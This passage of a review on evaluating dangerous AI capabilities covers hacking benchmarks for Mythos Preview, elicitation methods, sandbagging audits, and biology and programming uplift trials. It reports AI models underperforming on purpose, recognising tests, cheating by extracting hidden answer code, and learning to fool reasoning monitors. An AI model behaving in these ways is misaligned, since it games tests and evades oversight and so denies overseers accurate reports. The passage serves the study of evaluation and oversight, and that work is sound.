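Some security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, described the restricted release as "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not publish the details.

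The sceptics' best evidence was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Within weeks of the announcement, AISI tested it and found it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had already made it generally available, and no catastrophe had followed by June. If the two models were equally capable, it was hard to see why Mythos Preview had to be kept from the public.

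Epoch AI answered this argument in its review of 11 June. Many early comparisons had used the weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Many had also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Two new benchmarks, which appeared only after the April announcement, left much more room at the top:

- ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Its scoring has 16 levels, from triggering a flaw to running any code the attacker wants. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 flaws. No other model reached it on any flaw under the same conditions, though one did so on two flaws with its own special tools.
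- ExploitGym has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, and gives a model two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The benchmark's makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full attack, so Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of those that were possible.

The size of the gap between Anthropic's two models depends greatly on the test:

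| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, puzzles solved | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym, known flaws triggered | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full control out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |

Anthropic supported the development of both new benchmarks and ran its own models on them, so the results are not fully independent. However, ExploitBench's makers checked the records of its runs, and a program scored them without human judgement.

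Epoch AI also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Those intervals overlap, so the direct results on ExploitBench are better evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI partly agreed with the sceptics about finding them. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations were also spending far more on looking. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for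 transferring data, received one report of a minor flaw and four false reports from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

Curl is a hard test because those earlier tools had already removed the flaws they could find. On its own benchmark, the security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer often gave equally good or better results for less money.

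Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more that it made fewer false reports and judged severity better. Schneier may therefore have been largely right about finding flaws. The case for restricting the model still mostly holds, because Anthropic's main concern was that the model could turn flaws into complete attacks.

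### Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded by giving the model to defenders first. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic restricted access because of what its researchers had found in testing, and said that its safety framework had not required it to do so.

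In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that about 91% were real and 62% were of high or critical severity. This answered some of the doubts about the claims made in April, when experts had checked only 198 reports.

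Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to developers, who had fixed 75. Schneier was right that most were still unfixed, though the usual 90-day period for fixing them had not ended. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up, which limits how much extra warning time can help.

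On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other AI companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months. It said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other company did either. A week later it released a successor in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The US government soon ordered it to suspend access to them.

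### Early warning or late discovery

Anthropic did not know that Mythos Preview could build complete attacks until it had built the model and tested it. There were general signs beforehand. Scores were rising, the company expected them to keep rising, and early results during training suggested that the new model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough to spend 24 hours testing the model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, a step it had never taken before. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview in March would have had the dangerous capability before the public knew about it.

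For everyone else, the announcement was an early warning, because Anthropic had kept the model from the public. How early depends on which ability counts as dangerous. If finishing The Last Ones three times in ten counts, people had only a few weeks before GPT-5.5, which could do the same, became generally available. They had longer if the danger begins with the exploitation skills that ExploitBench measures.

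Extrapolating from the earlier trend would not have given defenders enough time to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that hacking ability would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026 if that trend had continued. A company that had planned to finish its defences by then would have been seven months late. AISI likewise cautions that its measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones do not predict how soon open-weight models will match this jump.

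Better benchmarks could have given earlier warning, but perhaps only by a few weeks. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of The Last Ones. Cheng and colleagues later ran ExploitBench and found that Opus 4.6 was also the first Claude model to do more than trigger flaws. If Anthropic had set its warning level at either result, Opus 4.6 would have reached it in February. The public would have had about two months of warning before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have had less than a month before its staff began using the model, which was already in training. To gain more time, the company would have needed a warning level that models before Opus 4.6 could reach, or tests of Mythos Preview earlier in its training.

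## Experiments on drawing out hidden ability

Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated networks depended partly on how many tokens AISI allowed it. Every test score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Testers can write better instructions, give the model tools, allow it more attempts and computing time, or train it further. A company that does little of this may get no warning of dangerous abilities that a more persistent attacker could draw out.

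*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well to the prompts that testers give it. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would produce good responses, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French-English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. Whether the ability comes from the model or the prompt matters less for early warning, because the danger is the same if an attacker can supply the dictionary too.

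### Instructions and tools

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to draw out hidden ability, and small changes can have large effects. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Changing the prompt can reveal only what a model can already do with the information and tools it has. Adding tools can reveal more, because the model can then look things up, run programs and correct its mistakes.

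The best-known example is from 2024 and involves CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests from Meta. Meta concluded that language models, as they were at the time, were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or cyberdefence. One group of tests involved buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a section of memory than that section can hold. A model received a program's source code and had to reply with only an input that would exploit the flaw. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an input that nearly worked.

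Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, considered this unrealistically difficult, since human researchers form a guess, test it and try again. Their system, Project Naptime, gave models a tool for browsing code, a debugger for watching the program run, and Python for calculations. A model could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the system automatically checked whether the attack had worked. The table shows scores on the buffer overflow tests as a percentage of the maximum.

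| Model | Original setup, 1 attempt | Original setup, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |

Meta had reported a score of 5% for GPT-4 Turbo. With better tools, the same model scored 71%, and it reached 100% with ten attempts. Extra attempts alone would not have raised the score this far, because every success in the original setup was a partial solution, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores there to level off at about 50%.

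The tools did almost nothing for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models struggle to use several tools in sequence without a mistake. Poor tools can therefore hide the most ability in the strongest models, which are the ones a warning system most needs to measure. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a simpler problem. Its prompt did not mention that it had to exploit a flaw, and when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, its score with 20 attempts rose from 26% to 72%.

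Despite these scores, Glazunov and Brand thought that models would have to improve substantially before they could help security researchers in their daily work. Every test program contained a flaw, whereas much of the real work is deciding where to look. Meta may therefore have been right in 2024 about the models' practical importance, but its scores were poor evidence for that conclusion.

Specialised software can also lower a score. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with METR's own agent software and with Codex, the software OpenAI makes for its coding models. The estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's software and less than an hour with Codex. The two sets of tasks differed slightly, but a tester who used only Codex would probably have underestimated the model by a factor of more than two.

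### Computing time and repeated attempts

Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. In hacking tests, this limit used to make little difference because models got stuck early. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the AI security company Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

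AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also tested larger budgets in other fields. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the model could continue. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in token budget | Gain in percentage points |
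|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already allow large computing budgets for them. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, barely rose with a budget 600 times larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. Larger budgets may therefore improve a model's hacking more than its advice on laboratory work.

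All ten models tested on AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model may fail such a task because it ran out of tokens, not because it lacked the ability. For recent models, the token limit seems to have constrained performance on these puzzles more than ability did.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week of work billions. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. But the relationship is loose, since Mythos Preview completed AISI's longest puzzles with far fewer tokens.

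Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' hacking time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours, at an 80% success rate. The higher figure is uncertain because AISI's longest puzzle takes an expert only 12 hours. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This weakens Kwa and colleagues' case for trusting the trend despite flawed measurements, because the error from a fixed budget has grown as models have improved.

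Testers can also use computing time to run separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The actual gain is often smaller, because a model fails some tasks on every attempt. In Naptime's tests on more complex memory flaws, after a correction for an unintentionally easy solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with one attempt and 51% with ten. If every flaw had been equally hard, ten attempts would have raised the score to 98%.

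Extra attempts also help more when someone can tell which one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised their scores by 25 percentage points when the software told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. A hacker finds out quickly whether an exploit works, but a person following a model's laboratory instructions may wait weeks for a result and still not know what went wrong.

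AISI's attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of its 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550. A large AI company can easily afford this, so it has little excuse for missing a hacking ability because it set the token budget too low. Costs rise quickly for longer tasks, though. In one of Epoch AI's tests, which asks models to rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens.

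### Planted abilities

Testers who can train a model further may bring out abilities that no prompt or tool would. But if a model improves after training, testers can't easily tell whether the training uncovered an ability or taught a new one. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model and testing whether a method recovers it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and compared the results with the models' performance with the password.

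Training on good examples worked best. In programming and mathematics, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on examples from one subject often recovered hidden ability in other subjects too.

Bad examples were much less useful. When the researchers used answers from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own full ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company trained the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

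Testers who have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model then produced too few correct answers to reward. Testers looking for an ability beyond that of human experts could face the same problem, since the model might never show it by chance.

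Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could identify models that were holding back. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless. A blue team had to work out which were which while the red team tried to mislead it.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes, which read a model's internal state. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. It suspected all three harmless models and was wrongly confident that only Cedar was fit for release. The team relied heavily on prompts, ranging from worked examples to Bible verses, but many of these raised harmless models' scores as much as Cedar's, or more. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also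 gave false alarms, and the team did not trust them.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer greatly increased Cedar's scores, and the team classified Cedar correctly. That made only two correct classifications out of five, partly because the team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles where Oak underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

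Training also raised some harmless models' scores, in one case by 10 points on a science exam, so it was better at recovering ability than at identifying deception. Recovery matters more for early warning, because a company that gets a model to show a dangerous ability can add safeguards even if it never learns why the model did not show it before.

The training example had to come from the same kind of test, because training on other tasks was unreliable. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the hidden ability, although it had worked in some earlier studies. A company would therefore need at least one good example for each dangerous ability it wants to rule out.

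These results may not carry over to abilities that nobody planted. A password is a simple switch, which training may remove more easily than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking a model took two to four times as many examples when the password was built in from the start of training as when it was added later. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues' red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they could do so without reasoning about it. A model that underperformed strategically without such training might be easier to catch, because its reasoning might reveal the strategy. The game also had only one blue team and, counting a practice round, ten models, too few to calculate reliable detection rates.

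Researchers are trying to make planted cases more demanding. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses an ordinary password-locked model and one designed to resist elicitation. As a starting point, the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This partly recovers the hidden ability without examples or training.

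Planted cases are most useful for finding out which elicitation methods don't work. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, its failure to find one in a new model is very weak evidence that the model has none. A method that succeeds on planted cases could still miss an ability that wasn't planted.

### Models that hold back or notice the test

Models can underperform when asked to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for particular scores on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform, and several closed models underperformed markedly. Because the models were following instructions, the result does not show that a model would hold back on its own initiative. But it means that a dishonest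 developer could make a model look weaker to an outside auditor.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to increase this awareness, and found that models then underperformed more, except in programming, where they wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but still produced correct code. Hacking tests that require working code may therefore be less vulnerable than written questions about biology. They are still somewhat vulnerable, since Taylor and colleagues' red team trained Oak to hold back on hacking puzzles.

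In 2025, METR evaluated whether OpenAI's GPT-5 or its near successors could cause a catastrophic loss of human control, and looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two kinds of evidence that it added to its usual test scores. First, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Second, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about how it had built and tested the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

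METR used the same approach that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. Among other things, OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the measured abilities matched what it expected from the increase in training;
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically;
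- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work.

These questions cover things an outside tester cannot learn from a score, but METR did not independently verify OpenAI's answers, so they are only as reliable as the company. OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

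METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's work that included the model's reasoning. Staff read 30 of them, and an AI monitor checked the other 51. The monitor flagged 7 for possible sandbagging, but staff reviewed these and found that all were false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging.

METR therefore confirmed no cases, but the sample was too small to rule out occasional sandbagging. If the monitor would also catch 79% of real cases, and the model had held back in 7% of its runs, there would still have been about a 5% chance of the monitor catching none in 51 runs. METR thought the model could probably tell it was taking a METR test, and described its own evidence against sandbagging as weak. It gave more weight to the fact that the model's results were in line with the trend and with other benchmarks.

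Reviewing a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is informative. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) found that monitors with access to the reasoning were highly effective when a task was too hard for the model to complete without reasoning, and that the model nearly always stated its plan in these cases. It also found that a model could learn to fool a monitor if researchers trained it against that monitor. The checklist's question about training is therefore essential, because reassuring reasoning is weak evidence if the developer trained the model to produce it.

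By 2026, METR had a more immediate problem with cheating. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
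|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often these occurred.

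METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but it means that outside testers may be unable to tell from test results alone whether a model is better behaved or better at hiding its behaviour.

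### How much margin a negative result needs

A model's failure on a test cannot prove that it lacks an ability, but a company can still use the result in its decisions if it records how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out and leaves a margin for later gains.

The record should at least state the model version, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and any further training. AISI also asks testers to report limits on steps, cost and time, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a tightly restricted test. A record that shows how the score changes with the budget is even more informative. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound on the model's ability. Testers could also report how well their methods recover planted abilities, as METR did when it gave its monitor's 79% detection rate.

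In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and also counting cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Together, these two changes roughly doubled the estimate.

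METR also calculated how far OpenAI's models might progress in the following six months. It resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It then assumed OpenAI might have had a similar model 60 days before the release, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the original estimate. METR thought most calculations of this kind would give less than 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was considering.

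GPT-5.6 Sol is a rough check on that forecast. Its time horizon in June 2026 was 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, so a fivefold margin would have been just about enough. If some of the model's cheating reflected real ability, the margin may have been too small.

The right margin depends on how thoroughly the company tested and how soon it will test again. Suppose a company retests every six months and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Progress between tests then requires a factor of about 3.2. After thorough elicitation, the company might add a factor of 2 for what it missed, similar to the difference METR found in its checks. After a hacking test with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it should add a factor of about 7, the difference AISI found between small and large budgets. If the danger threshold is at 40-hour tasks, as in the earlier example, the calculation is:

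| Quality of the test | Allowance for missed ability | Allowance for six months of progress | Total margin | Highest time horizon that still counts as a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 hours |
| Small token budget | 7 | 3.2 | 22 | 1.8 hours |

These numbers are illustrative, but a margin of 10% or 20% below a danger threshold seems far too small. For software and hacking, a factor of about six seems a reasonable minimum at the current pace. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, so a company could conclude that they fall below a danger threshold only if that threshold were above about 170 hours, or a month of work. Monthly tests would reduce the allowance for progress from a factor of 3.2 to 1.2, and the total margin to about 2.4.

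A company that publishes a model's weights needs a larger safety margin, because it cannot withdraw the model if someone later finds a better way to draw out its abilities. With a closed model, the company can retest when new methods appear and tighten its safeguards if necessary. AISI also points out that the cost per token is falling, so an attack that is too expensive today may become affordable.

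The calculation also requires a scale on which a factor of six is meaningful. Nobody has such a scale for help with biological weapons, and a chatbot's score on a virology quiz cannot be converted to one. To assess that danger, testers have to measure more directly how much a model helps people.

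## Trials with people: does AI help them do harm?

An uplift trial is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same safe stand-in for a harmful task, and compare the results. Without random assignment, the most determined people might all choose to use AI, which would make the comparison misleading.

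A benchmark tests a model by itself, so it can't show what people would have managed without the model. A trial can compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Suppose 30% of the people with AI complete a task. If only 3% of the other group complete it, AI has made success ten times as likely. If 28% do, the model adds almost nothing, even if it scores well on benchmarks. A trial also tests whether people can ask useful questions, notice the model's mistakes and carry out its advice.

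The result depends on the comparison group. Anthropic measures how much a model helps people compared with the tools they had in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. If it compared each model only with the one before, it could find a small gain every time and miss a large total gain.

The result of a trial also depends on who takes part. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A well-funded group can hire specialists, so a model matters most to such a group if it can replace someone the group can't recruit. Anthropic therefore has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and a higher one for replacing scarce experts in developing new ones. A trial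 with students provides little evidence of whether a model has reached the higher threshold.

### Plans on paper

Early trials tested only whether people could write a good plan. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. A similar study by the research organisation RAND, published a week earlier, found no clear effect.

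Anthropic ran a longer test in 2025, with groups of 8 to 10 people. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI companies, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

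To test Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult but already published virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
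| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet, scoring about 64% on the full grading scheme compared with about 37%. But nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked. The best had two critical errors. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical errors notable.

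These groups are too small for fine comparisons. People with Opus 4.6 made more errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours. The difference of 1.3 errors between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview could have similar causes.

The model alone also did about as well as a biologist using it. So for written work, a benchmark with a good grading scheme might have given Anthropic much the same information as the trial, at lower cost.

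Novices can gain even more on tasks they do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy across eight sets of biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure is 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task for which the researchers had given both groups the key paper, so much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding the right information.

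### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study of people with no laboratory experience. The study set out to measure how much AI helps them do practical work, separately from how much it helps them know what to do. It had about ten participants, too few for a statistically significant result.

A much larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 of them could use the internet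 but not AI, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

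The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's biggest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% against 63%).

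So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

After the trial, the researchers added an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks. It suggested that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chances, but it probably did not triple them.

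People with AI also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. This may be more useful for early warning than the main result, because researchers should be able to see AI helping with intermediate steps before many novices can finish the whole process. It is weaker evidence of danger, though, because completing only some of the steps does not produce a working virus.

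### Why quizzes and the laboratory disagree

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The novices in Active Site's trial could use o3, and most still failed. Models' lead over experts on quizzes has since grown. On the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images, experts averaged 22% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

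One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video, unlike a text answer, shows how to handle equipment.

But the need for hands-on skill may be a weaker barrier than many people assume. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find hard. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that a lack of experience is therefore poor protection.

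Novices may also have used the models badly. Experts write quiz questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation.

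The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any laboratory work.

Poor laboratory skill may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 completed the task. But many had also requested the wrong materials, and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count. The other participants might have failed even with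 the right materials and method, so the true effect of the bad advice is uncertain.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so the 2025 trial is weaker evidence about current models. The finding also suggests a better benchmark, in which testers give a model the novices' own questions and score its advice on the decisions the novices got wrong.

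AI companies are also making their biology benchmarks more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments, because benchmarks built on images from published papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another new test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out a simulated laboratory project on its own. These tests still don't include people using the AI.

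### Software developers

Benchmarks and trials have given conflicting results about programming too. In July 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

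Models at the time did well on programming benchmarks, which suggested that AI would save time. But the developers already knew their projects thoroughly and had to meet high standards that an automatic test might not check. They also had to read and correct what the AI wrote. They mistakenly believed that it had helped, which shows that users' impressions can be unreliable. Uplift trials in biology often include participants' own ratings, which could be wrong in the same way.

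METR began a new trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now seemed to be 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

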